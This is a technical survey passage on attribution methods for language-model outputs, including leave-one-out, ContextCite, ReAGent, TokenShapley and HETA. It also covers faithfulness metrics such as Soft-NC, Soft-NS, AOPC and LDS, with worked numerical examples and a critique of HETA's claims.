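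AT2 initially requires about 64,000 forward passes. After that, scoring a prompt takes less than half the time of one forward pass, in addition to the pass that produced the answer. After about 2,000 prompts, AT2 has used less total compute than a method that runs the model 32 times for every prompt.

Attention rollout needs few passes through the model but a lot of memory. For a prompt of 2,000 tokens, a model with 32 layers of 32 heads produces about 4 billion attention weights, which fast implementations of attention avoid storing. Abnar and Zuidema's alternative, attention flow, treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the largest flow from each token to the output. The computation it needs grows with the fourth power of the prompt's length, which Deiseroth and colleagues considered too much for large language models.

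## Removing text, as a method and as a test

The most direct way to test whether an answer depends on a sentence is to delete the sentence and run the model again. Most versions of this method need only the probability of the answer, not gradients, attention weights or hidden states. Researchers use removal to compute attribution scores. They also use it to grade scores from any other method, since deleting the sentences a good method ranks highest should change the output more than deleting others.

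### Leave-one-out

Leave-one-out deletes each sentence in turn and uses the fall in log-probability as its score:

$$a_i = \log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C \setminus s_i, Q).$$

Here $C$ is the context (the supplied passages), $s_i$ is one of its sentences, $Q$ is the question, which always stays in the prompt, and $R$ is the answer. In the running example, $R$ is the target token "leaves". Suppose a model gives it these probabilities, all of them invented:

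| Passages left in the prompt | Probability of "leaves" | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.80 | −0.223 |
| Photosynthesis only | 0.84 | −0.174 |
| Village only | 0.40 | −0.916 |
| Neither | 0.50 | −0.693 |

The photosynthesis sentence scores −0.223 − (−0.916) = 0.693. The village sentence scores −0.049, because the model is slightly more likely to answer "leaves" without it. The scores sum to 0.644, but deleting both sentences lowers the log-probability by only 0.470. Leave-one-out scores needn't add up to the total effect, because each sentence is deleted with all the others still in the prompt.

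The method needs one run of the model for each sentence. On TyDi QA, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia articles, Cohen-Wang and colleagues count an average of 166 sentences per context and a maximum of 872.

### ContextCite

ContextCite needs far fewer runs. It deletes many sentences at once, at random, and then estimates which deletions mattered. A list $v$ of ones and zeros records which of the $d$ sentences stay in the prompt. Each sentence has an even chance of staying, independently of the others. For each of $n$ such lists, the method runs the model on the shortened context and records $f(v)$, the probability of the original answer, without generating a new one.

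ContextCite then converts each probability to log-odds:

$$g(v) = \log \frac{f(v)}{1 - f(v)}.$$

Finally, it fits a linear model that predicts $g(v)$ from the sentences that stayed, by choosing the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(g(v_i) - b - \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j v_{ij}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{d} |w_j|.$$

The weights are the attribution scores. The last term is the LASSO penalty, which sets the weights of unhelpful sentences to exactly zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use $\lambda = 0.01$.

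ContextCite uses log-odds because probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, while a linear model can predict any number. The choice matters most when the language model is confident. A rise in probability from 0.98 to 0.99 increases the log-probability by only 0.01 but the log-odds by 0.70, so a sentence can get a sizeable ContextCite score even if it barely changes the log-probability.

The running example has only four combinations of passages, with log-odds of 1.39, 1.66, −0.41 and 0. Without the penalty, each sentence's weight is the average effect of adding it, with and without the other sentence present. The weight is 1.72 for the photosynthesis sentence, the average of 1.79 and 1.66, and −0.34 for the village sentence. The penalty would shrink both weights slightly towards zero.

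Real prompts have too many combinations of sentences to try them all. In one example, about the weather in Antarctica, the context had 98 sentences and the method used 32 runs. So few runs can be enough because an answer usually depends on a handful of sentences. If $k$ of the $d$ sentences matter, the number of runs needed grows roughly with $k \log d$, so doubling the length of the context adds few runs. In the Antarctica example, two sentences accounted for most of the effect, and the effect of deleting both was close to the sum of their separate effects, as the linear model assumes. This assumption can fail when several sentences contain the same information.

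Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, average attention, gradient norms and text similarity. In their tests with planted attacks, it gave the hidden instructions the highest score more than 95% of the time.

ContextCite can explain any stretch of the answer, including a single token. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also ran it with single words, rather than sentences, as the units to delete. The linear model predicted the effects of deleting words less well, possibly because words depend on each other more than sentences do. Pramanik and colleagues incorrectly describe ContextCite as limited to whole sentences and unable to condition on the next token.

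ContextCite can miss a source when it explains a later part of an answer. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the age follows from the first sentence of the answer, which stays fixed while ContextCite deletes parts of the context, so the source of the birth year may get no credit for the age. This can't happen when the target is the first token of the answer, because no answer text comes before it.

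### ReAGent

Deleting single tokens leaves broken sentences, so Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, replace tokens instead. The replacements come from RoBERTa, a smaller language model trained to fill in blanks using the text on both sides. ReAGent starts with random scores and repeats these steps:

1. Pick 30% of the prompt's tokens at random and replace them with RoBERTa's predictions.
2. Measure $\Delta p$, the fall in the probability of the target token.
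3. Add $\log\frac{1+\Delta p}{1-\Delta p}$ to the running total of every replaced token, and subtract the same amount from every other token's total.
4. Apply the softmax function to the totals, which makes the scores positive and makes them add up to one.

ReAGent stops the loop when it can replace the lowest-scoring 70% of the tokens and the model still ranks the target token among its top three predictions.

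Suppose one round replaces "leaves" along with some irrelevant words, and the probability of the target falls from 0.80 to 0.50. The score of every replaced token, including the irrelevant ones, then rises by 0.62, and the score of every other token falls by 0.62. If only "leaves" matters, its score rises in every round that lowers the probability. An irrelevant word's score rises in about 30% of those rounds and falls in the rest, so "leaves" ends up with a higher score.

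On six GPT and OPT models with up to 6.7 billion parameters, ReAGent's loop took between 108 and 364 rounds on average. When Zhao and Shan used random words from the vocabulary as replacements, it took more than 3,000 rounds. They also average the scores from three separate runs of the loop, so ReAGent takes much more compute than ContextCite with 32 runs of the model.

The stopping rule checks whether the target is still predictable, not whether the scores have settled. A model that can predict "leaves" from a few words of the question might satisfy the rule after very few rounds, with the scores still close to their random starting values.

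### Shapley values and TokenShapley

A sentence's effect depends on which other sentences are present. The Shapley value deals with this by averaging over all the possibilities. For a set $D$ of $N$ pieces of text and a function $v(S)$ that measures the result with only the pieces in $S$, the value of piece $z$ is

$$\phi_z = \sum_{S \subseteq D\setminus\{z\}} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{z\}) - v(S)\big].$$

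Here $|S|$ is the number of pieces in $S$, and the fraction gives every subset size the same total weight. If $v$ is the log-probability of "leaves", the photosynthesis sentence raises it by 0.693 when the village sentence is present and by 0.519 when it is absent, so its value is the average, 0.606. The village sentence has a value of −0.136. The two values add up to 0.470, the full effect of the two sentences.

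The number of subsets doubles with each added piece, so computing exact Shapley values quickly becomes impractical for a language model. *TokenShapley* avoids this by replacing the model's output with a vote among stored examples. For each token of the context, it stores the token and a numerical representation of the text before it. It then looks up the entries whose preceding text most resembles the question and the answer so far. These entries vote on the next token, with closer matches counting for more. The value $v(S)$ is 1 if the actual answer token wins the vote and 0 otherwise. An existing algorithm computes exact Shapley values for this kind of vote in time proportional to $N^2$.

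A context token can raise the vote for the answer token only if the two are identical, so every other token scores zero or below. In the running example, "leaves" could get a positive score but "chloroplasts" never could. The method removes entries from a lookup table and never runs the language model on a shortened prompt. Like hidden-state matching, it can therefore find text that supports the answer but can't establish that the text influenced it.

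### A surrogate for closed models

Some commercial models return only text, without probabilities. For these models, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) train a substitute called ESCI in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*. At its core is an energy-based model, a network that gives a prompt and a response a single number, the energy, which should be low when the two belong together. They train it on real prompts and responses from the commercial model, along with mismatched pairs and responses written by people or other models.

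A second network is then trained to select prompt sentences for a given sentence of the response. Training rewards a selection if the selected sentences fit the response sentence well, the leftover sentences fit it badly, and the selection is small.

Training ESCI takes about 20,000 queries to the closed model, and explaining a prompt afterwards takes none. Rezaee and colleagues compare it with a version of LIME, an older method that also fits a linear model to random removals. This version of LIME needs 1,000 queries for each prompt, so ESCI uses fewer queries in total after about 20 prompts.

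Rezaee and colleagues describe the result as observational attribution, not causal modelling. ESCI learns which sentences usually go with which responses, so if a model answered "leaves" from memory without using the photosynthesis sentence, ESCI would probably still select that sentence. ESCI also needs separate training for each model, and the versions they tested were specific to one task.

### Log-probability drops and deletion curves

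The top-k log-probability drop grades a method by deleting the $k$ sentences it scores highest:

$$\text{Top-}k\text{-drop} = \log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C \setminus \text{top-}k, Q).$$

With the invented probabilities above, a method that ranks the photosynthesis sentence first gets a top-1 drop of 0.693, and a method that ranks the village sentence first gets −0.049. At $k = 2$, every method gets 0.470, because both sentences are removed. The measure depends only on which sentences rank highest, so the sizes and signs of the scores don't matter.

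The linear datamodeling score (LDS) does take sizes and signs into account. It deletes random sets of sentences and, for each set, predicts the result by adding up the scores of the sentences that stayed. It then compares the predicted and actual orders:

$$\mathrm{LDS} = \rho\Big(\{f(v_1),\dots,f(v_m)\},\ \Big\{\sum_j a_j v_{1j},\dots,\sum_j a_j v_{mj}\Big\}\Big),$$

where $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders agree fully and −1 when one reverses the other.

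ContextCite's weights in the running example, 1.72 and −0.34, put the four combinations in the right order, so its LDS is 1. A method that gives the photosynthesis sentence 3 and the village sentence 1 also ranks the sentences correctly, but it predicts that the model does best with both sentences and worst with neither, so its LDS is 0.6. Equal scores for both sentences give an LDS of 0.32. The LDS therefore penalises methods whose scores can't be negative, such as attention rollout, whenever some text works against the answer, but the top-k drop doesn't.

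Deletion curves track the output as researchers delete more and more text, either most relevant first (MoRF) or least relevant first (LeRF). If the relevance scores are good, the output should fall quickly under MoRF and slowly under LeRF. Zhang and colleagues ran a LeRF test when they deleted the lowest-scoring tokens of a prompt and checked whether the model still answered correctly.

The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which Samek and colleagues proposed in 2016, averages the drop over the steps of the curve:

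$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\big[f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\big].$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the prompt after $k$ deletions, and $f$ is the output under study, such as the log-probability. For a method that ranks the photosynthesis sentence first, the MoRF drops are 0, 0.693 and 0.470, with an average of 0.39. The LeRF drops are 0, −0.049 and 0.470, with an average of 0.14. The two averages are swapped for a method that ranks the village sentence first.

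AOPC depends on which percentages of tokens are chosen as steps. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) uses 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. Texts in its shortest dataset average 18 tokens, so 1% is less than one token.

### Soft-NC and Soft-NS

Two common tests for classifiers compare the highest-scoring tokens with the rest. Comprehensiveness measures how far the probability of the predicted label falls when those tokens are removed, and sufficiency measures how close the probability stays to its original value when only those tokens are kept. Both treat the chosen tokens alike, so a token that scores 0.9 counts no more than one that scores 0.3.

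Zhao and Aletras designed soft versions that use the whole set of scores. These randomly set some of the numbers in each token's embedding to zero instead of deleting whole tokens. In soft normalised sufficiency (Soft-NS), each number in the embedding of token $i$ stays with probability $a_i$, the token's importance score, which must lie between 0 and 1. In soft normalised comprehensiveness (Soft-NC), each number stays with probability $1 - a_i$, so the most important tokens lose the most.

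Let $D(X') = \max(0,\ p(\hat y \mid X) - p(\hat y \mid X'))$ be the fall in the probability of the predicted label $\hat y$ when the masked input $X'$ replaces the original $X$, and let $D(0)$ be the fall when every embedding is zero. The formulas in the 2023 paper then simplify to

$$\text{Soft-NC} = \frac{D(X'_{\text{remove}})}{D(0)}, \qquad \text{Soft-NS} = 1 - \frac{D(X'_{\text{keep}})}{D(0)}.$$

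Higher scores are better for both Soft-NC and Soft-NS. Soft-NC can't be negative, because it divides one non-negative quantity by another. Soft-NS is negative when the masked input lowers the probability more than a blank one does. If the probability is 0.80 on the original, 0.20 on the blank input and 0.10 on the masked input, Soft-NS is 1 − 0.70/0.60, or −0.17.

Zhao and Shan adapted both measures to text generation. They replaced the fall in one label's probability with the Hellinger distance between the model's full output distributions before and after masking:

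$$H(P, P') = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\sqrt{\sum_i \big(\sqrt{p_i} - \sqrt{p'_i}\big)^2}.$$

This distance is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1. If $H'$ is the distance after masking and $H_0$ the distance for a blank input, then

$$\text{Soft-NC} = \frac{H'_{\text{remove}}}{H_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\ H_0 - H'_{\text{keep}})}{H_0}.$$

Neither score can be negative in this version. The *ReAGent* results include negative values because Zhao and Shan divide each score by the score of randomly assigned attributions and publish the logarithm of the ratio. A negative value therefore means "worse than random". For example, a method that scores half as well as random attributions gets about −0.69 with natural logarithms. The negative Soft-NC values that Pramanik and colleagues publish for some baselines must also come from rescaling, because the formula can't produce them.

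Using the full distribution also weakens the measure's link to the answer. If masking shifts the probabilities of unlikely words, the Hellinger distance changes even when the probability of "leaves" stays the same.

The evidence that soft masking improves on deletion is modest. Zhao and Aletras checked how often a real attribution method beat random scores on each measure, using BERT-type classifiers. For comprehensiveness, it did so in 52.9% of comparisons with soft masking (Soft-NC) and 39.4% without. For sufficiency, the figures were 46.2% and 34.9%. Only Soft-NC exceeded the 50% expected by chance, though ties may explain part of the others' shortfall, since any masking that fails to lower the probability gets the same value.

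*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) identifies a more basic flaw. The scores determine how much text remains after masking, so methods with different average scores are tested on different amounts of text. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, masking with random scores left 80 tokens on average, while masking with Integrated Gradients left 18. Random scores then got a Soft-NS of 0.132, against 0.089 for Integrated Gradients, possibly only because the model had more text to read.

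Huang and Chan correct for this by raising every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each method and prompt so that the average score equals a fixed value $\pi$. All methods then keep the same expected amount of text. They repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the resulting curve.

ReAGent, which Zhao and Shan had found best in 17 of 18 averaged comparisons, lost its lead under the corrected Soft-NC. Huang and Chan tested it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. It averaged 0.761 on one model, where random scores got 0.779, and 0.502 on the other, where random scores got 0.499. On the corrected Soft-NS, it beat random scores on both models but came behind every other method. Huang and Chan ran ReAGent with settings that needed less computation, which may have lowered its results. Still, a method that did far better than random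 scores on the original measure should not fall to their level once the amount of text is equal, unless the original measure reflected something else.

### Prompts with missing text

Language models learn from ordinary text, so a prompt with gaps in it may change the output simply because it is odd. Zhao and Aletras argue that a model is unlikely to reason about a corrupted input as it does about the full text. A fall in the answer's probability would then reflect both the loss of a sentence's information and the oddness of the remaining text. This objection applies to removal both as a method and as a test.

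Deleting a sentence can also change the meaning of the remaining text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "he" refers to John.

Removing text can leave a prompt that doesn't resemble ordinary text, and how serious this problem is depends on what researchers remove. Deleting the whole photosynthesis sentence leaves a fluent prompt, but deleting only "leaves" produces "occurs in the of the plant". Zeroing parts of embeddings departs further from ordinary text because the result usually matches no real token. Huang and Chan acknowledge that their corrected measures still have this problem.

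Replacing words keeps the text more natural but adds information. If RoBERTa replaces "leaves" with "roots", the prompt contains evidence for a wrong answer, and the probability of "leaves" may fall further than it would with no evidence. If RoBERTa predicts "leaves" again, the replacement has no effect.

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid relying on a single replacement by averaging over every token in the vocabulary. For prompt $p$ and response $r$, the score of the token at position $\mu$ is

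$$A_\mu = \log\frac{P(r \mid p)}{\sum_{t} P(r \mid p_{\mu\to t})\,B(t)},$$

where $p_{\mu\to t}$ is the prompt with token $t$ at that position, and $B(t)$ is the probability of $t$ given the rest of the prompt. Models only predict forwards, so Shilpika and colleagues use Bayes' rule to get $B(t)$ from how well $t$ fits both the text before it and the text after it. Plausible replacements then count for more than odd ones.

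The sum includes the original token, which limits the score. If the rest of the prompt gives "leaves" a 90% probability at its position in the photosynthesis sentence, its score can't exceed −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, however much the other replacements would change the answer. The score therefore measures what a token adds to the rest of the prompt, which is little if the token is predictable. Computing the sum exactly takes a run of the model for every token in the vocabulary, at every position in the prompt.

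These approaches give different scores because a sentence's effect is always relative to what takes its place, and each approach puts something different there. Integrated Gradients scores depend on the chosen baseline in much the same way. Deletion is a reasonable comparison for whole sentences that don't refer to each other, as in the running example. For single tokens, the choice of replacement can matter as much as the choice of attribution method.

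### Grading removal by removal

Another objection is that removal tests favour removal methods. The clearest case is leave-one-out, which measures the top-1 drop for every sentence and ranks sentences by it, so no other method can do better on that test. ContextCite has a milder advantage on the LDS, which uses the same kind of random deletions that ContextCite learns from, though not the same ones.

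Rezaee and colleagues call this circular and prefer a different test. They run the model with only the selected sentences and again without them, and use a separate classifier to judge whether each new text still implies the original sentence. The score is the difference between the two judgements. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote biographies from lists of facts, ESCI scored 0.108 and simple string matching 0.060. When they measured log-probabilities instead, string matching scored 0.725 and ESCI 0.124.

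The reversal shows how much the results depend on the output measure, but it is weak evidence of circularity. String matching doesn't use log-probabilities, and Rezaee and colleagues attribute its high score to wording copied from the prompt. Leave-one-out does use them, and it still beat ESCI on the classifier's test, scoring 0.123. That test also alters the prompt by deleting text, so it changes only how researchers measure the output. It also doesn't control for how many sentences a method selects, although selecting more of the prompt tends to help.

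Tests where the evidence is known in advance don't require removing text. Zhao and Shan ran one on GPT-2 medium with prompts that lead the model to complete a pair of related words, such as "Japan" and "Tokyo", with an irrelevant sentence in between. They checked whether the top-scoring tokens included the first word of the pair and whether they excluded the irrelevant sentence. ReAGent's top tokens included the first word in 93.0% of cases, compared with 98.7% for Integrated Gradients and 100% for Gradient SHAP, a related method. They excluded the irrelevant sentence in 71.0% of cases, compared with 93.0% for attention rollout, whose top tokens included the first word in only 35.7% of cases. ReAGent did reasonably well on both measures but led on neither, whereas it led in nearly every comparison on Soft-NC and Soft-NS.

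The main reply to the objection is that removal tests are supposed to reward methods that predict the effects of removal. If faithfulness means matching what changes the model's output, leave-one-out's advantage is fair, as long as the deletion in the test is the change that users care about. Removal tests are also useful for comparing methods that need less compute, such as AT2 or gradients, by how closely they approximate removal. The reply is less convincing for tests that zero out parts of embeddings, because nobody using a language model needs to know what it would do with such an input.

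## Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution

Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA), which Pramanik and colleagues introduced together with DSA, reads a model's internal values and also removes text. The score of prompt token $i$ is

$$a_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i).$$

$M_i$ measures how much attention leads from token $i$ to the position where the model predicts the answer. $S_i$ measures how sharply the answer's log-probability curves as the token's embedding changes, and $I_i$ measures how far the model's predictions shift when HETA masks the token. The weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 0.5 in the experiments. The scores are never negative. *Can Linear Attributions Explain Nonlinear LLMs?*, an earlier workshop paper by Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues, presented the same formula and weights under the name HEAT.

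### The attention gate

Pramanik and colleagues call $M$ a causal gate. It adds up contributions from every layer $\ell$ and attention head $h$:

$$M_i = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{\ell,h} \Phi^{(\ell,h)}_i\,\big\lVert V^{(\ell,h)}_i W^{(\ell,h)}_O \big\rVert_1.$$

Here $\Phi_i$ is the attention rollout from token $i$ to the final position, so the gate is a form of attention rollout. $V_i$ is the value vector, the information a head copies when it attends to the token, and $W_O$ converts it into what the head adds to the hidden state. The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ sums absolute values, and $Z$ makes the gate sum to one over the prompt.

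Unlike plain rollout, the norm from Kobayashi et al. (2020) accounts for how much each head copies. It still doesn't show whether the copied information favoured "leaves" or "roots".

Pramanik and colleagues prove that a token with no path to the target scores zero. But in an ordinary transformer, softmax gives every earlier token some attention, so every prompt token has a path. The gate therefore rescales the scores without blocking any, and it can change their order. Suppose the gate gives 0.40 of its weight to the opening "The" and 0.05 to "leaves", while $\beta S + \gamma I$ is 0.06 for "The" and 0.45 for "leaves". The final scores are 0.024 and 0.0225, so the gate moves "The" ahead of "leaves".

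To test the gate, Pramanik and colleagues replaced individual tokens' contributions to the final position with values from a reference run and measured the fall in the answer's log-probability. On GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, the rank correlation between scores and measured effects was 0.78 for HETA, 0.53 without the gate and 0.49 for plain attention rollout. On Llama-3.1-70B, the correlations were 0.75, 0.51 and 0.47. Replacing the contributions of the top five tokens on GPT-J cut the answer's probability by about 13% when the tokens were ranked with the gate and 9% when they were ranked without it.

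These results support the gate, but the test suits it well because the intervention acts on the same connections that the gate measures. One baseline, which ranked tokens by the effects of an intervention, had a puzzlingly low correlation of 0.62 on GPT-J. A ranking by the test's own measurements would correlate perfectly, so the baseline must have used a different intervention.

### The curvature term

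A gradient measures slope, and the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives, measures how that slope changes. The Hessian has one entry for each pair of numbers in the prompt's embeddings. GPT-J uses 4,096 numbers per token, so the Hessian of a 512-token prompt has about 4.4 trillion entries.

HETA avoids building this matrix by using Hessian-vector products. Such a product shows how the whole gradient changes when the input moves in one chosen direction. Software computes it by differentiating the gradient again, which takes one forward and two backward passes, according to Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. HETA's estimate is

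$$S_i \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\big\lVert \Pi_i H\,(\Pi_i r_k)\big\rVert_1,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the target token's log-probability, $r_k$ is a random list of +1s and −1s, and $\Pi_i$ keeps only the numbers that belong to token $i$. In other words, HETA picks a random direction for token $i$'s embedding, computes how token $i$'s own gradient changes along it, and adds up the absolute changes. It averages the result over $m$ random directions.

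This formula, equation 3 in the HETA paper, includes only a token's curvature with itself. The paper's appendix instead defines $S_i$ as the sum of the absolute values of all entries in the token's rows of the Hessian, including those that pair it with other tokens. For example, in $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, the effect of changing one input depends only on the other's value, so each input's second derivative with itself is 0, while their mixed second derivative is 1. Equation 3 therefore gives both inputs a score of 0, and the appendix definition gives both a score of 1.

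The running example suggests this kind of interaction, where "leaves" matters because the question asks about photosynthesis. Pramanik and colleagues say the curvature term captures interactions between tokens, but their algorithm uses equation 3, which leaves out the entries for those interactions.

The two definitions differ even within a single token. If a row of the Hessian contains two entries of 1, the appendix's definition gives 2. With random signs, the entries add up to 2 or −2 half the time and cancel otherwise, so equation 3 gives an average of 1.

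### Curvature in flat regions

The curvature term does not help in the flat-region example that Pramanik and colleagues use to justify it. The example is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 2)$ at (0, 0), where the gradient is zero. All second derivatives there are also zero, so $S$ is zero for both inputs.

The paper's smooth example, softplus, has the same problem. Softplus, $\ln(1+e^z)$, is a rounded version of ReLU. Its slope is the sigmoid function $\sigma(z)$, and its second derivative is $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$. At $z = -5$ these are 0.0067 and 0.0066. As $z$ decreases further, they become almost identical, so the curvature vanishes as fast as the gradient.

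Only the masking term compares the output at two separate points, so only it can detect the effect of a larger change. The mask must still move the input out of the flat region. For example, masking $x_1$ with a zero would change nothing at (0, 0), because $x_1$ is already zero.

Much the same is true of a confident language model. Suppose it chooses between two tokens and gives the answer probability $p$. As the gap between their logits grows, $\ln p$ rises with a slope of $1-p$ and a second derivative of $-p(1-p)$. At $p = 0.99$, these are 0.01 and −0.0099.

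*Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion for networks built from ReLU and related functions. It proves that adding the Hessian barely changes an explanation when the predicted class has a probability near 1 and there are many classes. On ImageNet photographs, explanations with and without the Hessian could differ substantially when the model was unsure. The paper only conjectures that including the Hessian makes the explanation more faithful in those cases.

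There is better evidence for using curvature in another way. Zhang and Wang studied changes to components inside a model, such as attention heads. For a known change $\delta$ to a component, they estimated the effect on the log-probability as

$$\nabla f\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta.$$

The errors below are averages over the five components with the largest true effects, given as percentages of the range of true effects. On Llama-3.1-8B, in a task that requires choosing the right name to finish a sentence, the error was 19.8% with the gradient alone and 8.4% with the curvature added. Splitting the change into five smaller steps reduced it to 3.5%. On factual questions, the error fell much less, from 53.2% to 48.7% with five steps. On Pythia-410M, a single curvature correction overshot and raised the error in the name task from 22.3% to 47.5%, though five steps brought it down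 to 18.0%.

HETA uses curvature differently. It leaves out the gradient, measures curvature along random directions instead of the actual change, and discards the sign. If a token's effect on the log-probability were linear, $S$ would be zero however steep the slope. Zhang and Wang's results therefore lend little support to $S$. They also don't show that second derivatives are essential, because Integrated Gradients, with the same number of backward passes, tied with the five-step correction on seven of the nine tasks with smaller models and did worse on the other two.

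### The masking term

For each token, HETA replaces the embedding with a zero vector, an average embedding or a special placeholder, and runs the model again. It then compares the two output distributions using the KL divergence:

$$I_i = \sum_v P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{P^{(i)}(v)}.$$

$P(v)$ is the original probability of vocabulary token $v$, and $P^{(i)}(v)$ is its probability with token $i$ masked. Suppose the model assigns probability only to "leaves", at 0.80, and "roots", at 0.20. If masking a word changes these to 0.40 and 0.60, the divergence is 0.33. If masking another word raises "leaves" to 0.95, the divergence is 0.14. The second word made the answer "leaves" less likely, but its score is still positive.

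The divergence covers the whole distribution, so it would be the same if the target token were "roots". The gate, like plain rollout, doesn't depend on the target token either, so the curvature term is the only part of HETA that does.

Even this link to the target token can disappear, because Pramanik and colleagues optionally replace the Hessian with a Gauss–Newton or Fisher approximation for numerical stability. This approximation keeps the curvature of the softmax but drops that of the network. It comes from the same second-order approximation to the KL divergence that Liu and colleagues used for Fisher Scope, so it is the same for every target token. Both $S$ and $I$ then measure shifts in the whole distribution, $S$ from tiny changes to a token and $I$ from masking it, so HETA would return identical scores for the targets "leaves" and "roots".

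### What each part contributes

Pramanik and colleagues removed parts of HETA and tested the remaining versions on GPT-J, with 1,000 examples from each dataset:

| Version | DSA | Soft-NC | Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full HETA | 4.70 | 9.78 | 2.31 |
| Gate only | 2.21 | 3.12 | 1.52 |
| Hessian only | 2.97 | 2.89 | 1.45 |
| KL only | 2.74 | 2.23 | 1.21 |
| Hessian and KL, no gate | 1.68 | 4.31 | 1.84 |
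| Hessian and KL, equal gate for all tokens | 1.54 | 3.89 | 1.76 |

DSA subtracts one share of the attribution mass from another, so it can't exceed 1 when the scores are non-negative. The published values must be on some other scale, so only comparisons between them mean much.

Full HETA does best on all three measures. The gate appears to matter most, since removing it lowers DSA from 4.70 to 1.68. The last two versions should have the same DSA, because multiplying every score by the same number leaves the shares unchanged. Their 0.14 gap is within the reported variation between runs.

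Other gaps are harder to explain. When HETA adds the Hessian and KL terms and scales the result to sum to one, each token's share is a weighted average of its shares under the two terms, so on any one prompt the combination's DSA must lie between those of the two terms. If the single-term versions omit the gate, as Pramanik and colleagues describe them, the combination without the gate should score between 2.74 and 2.97, but it scores 1.68. If they include the gate, full HETA should fall in that range, but it scores 4.70. An average over many prompts can fall outside the range, but only if the balance between the terms varies a lot from prompt to prompt.

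It is unclear whether the single-term versions, "KL only" and "Hessian only", included the gate. In separate tests of stability and agreement with the labels, setting $\beta$ to 0 in the full formula gave exactly the same three results as "KL only", and setting $\gamma$ to 0 gave the same results as "Hessian only". This suggests that the single-term versions did include the gate.

Two other comparisons support using the Hessian. Replacing it with squared gradients on GPT-J lowered the AOPC from 0.61 to 0.52 and the F1 score for agreement with the labelled tokens from 0.89 to 0.81. Pramanik and colleagues also removed one part of the method at a time and averaged the results over GPT-J, Phi-3-Medium, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-3B. The F1 score for finding the evidence behind a whole answer fell from 0.81 to 0.72 without the Hessian, to 0.69 without the KL term and to 0.64 without the gate.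 The Hessian thus helped, but less than the other two parts, both on this measure and on the four other measures of accuracy and usefulness in the comparison.

### The theoretical claims

Pramanik and colleagues describe HETA as the solution to an optimisation problem. Suppose someone masks many different sets of tokens $R$ and measures the fall in log-probability, $\Delta g(R)$, for each. The best weights are those that minimise

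$$\mathbb{E}_R\Big[\Big(\Delta g(R) - \sum_{i\in R} M_i(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)\Big)^2\Big], \qquad \beta,\gamma \ge 0.$$

HETA's optimality theorem proves that these weights give the best fit among scores of the form $M_i(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$. This is a standard property of least squares and would hold even if $S_i$ were the length of the word, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer this form to any other. The form also can't fit a token that opposes the answer, because masking such a token raises the answer's log-probability and HETA's scores can't be negative.

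The theorem applies only when $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are fitted to the measured falls in log-probability, but the experiments fix both at 0.5. Pramanik and colleagues tried five pairs of weights, and the equal pair did best overall, but each pair had to sum to 1. Because the gate also sums to 1 across tokens, the resulting scores can be far too small to match the measured falls. For example, suppose there are 100 tokens, each with a gate of 0.01, no curvature and a KL term of 0.02. If masking each token lowers the log-probability by 0.02, the best $\gamma$ for single-token removals is 100. DSA rescales the scores, so their size doesn't affect it, but the ratio of $\beta$ to $\gamma$ does. Equal weights also don't give $S$ and $I$ equal influence, because $S$ adds up thousands of second derivatives and the formula doesn't put the two on the same scale.

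According to another theorem in the paper, HETA has a smaller error than gradients or KL divergence alone. The upper bound on HETA's error is the smaller of those two methods' bounds minus an amount proportional to $\beta$. If $\beta$ is large enough, this bound is negative, but an absolute error can't be negative. The inequality therefore can't hold for every $\beta$, although the theorem is stated that way, so it doesn't establish that HETA is more faithful.

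### Runtime and memory

Pramanik and colleagues also tested cheaper versions. The low-rank version keeps only the 64 strongest directions of the Hessian, and the windowed version processes the prompt in overlapping pieces of 512 tokens. Their default combines the two. They give these figures for 1,000 prompts of 1,024 tokens on GPT-J, using one A100 graphics processor with 80 GB of memory:

| Version | Runtime (seconds) | Peak memory (GB) | DSA |
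|---|---|---|---|
| Full HETA | 455 | 53.2 | 4.70 |
| Low-rank Hessian | 330 | 41.6 | 4.55 |
| Hessian from 4 layers | 305 | 39.9 | 4.38 |
| Windows | 295 | 34.1 | 4.29 |
| Low-rank Hessian and windows | 245 | 31.7 | 4.52 |

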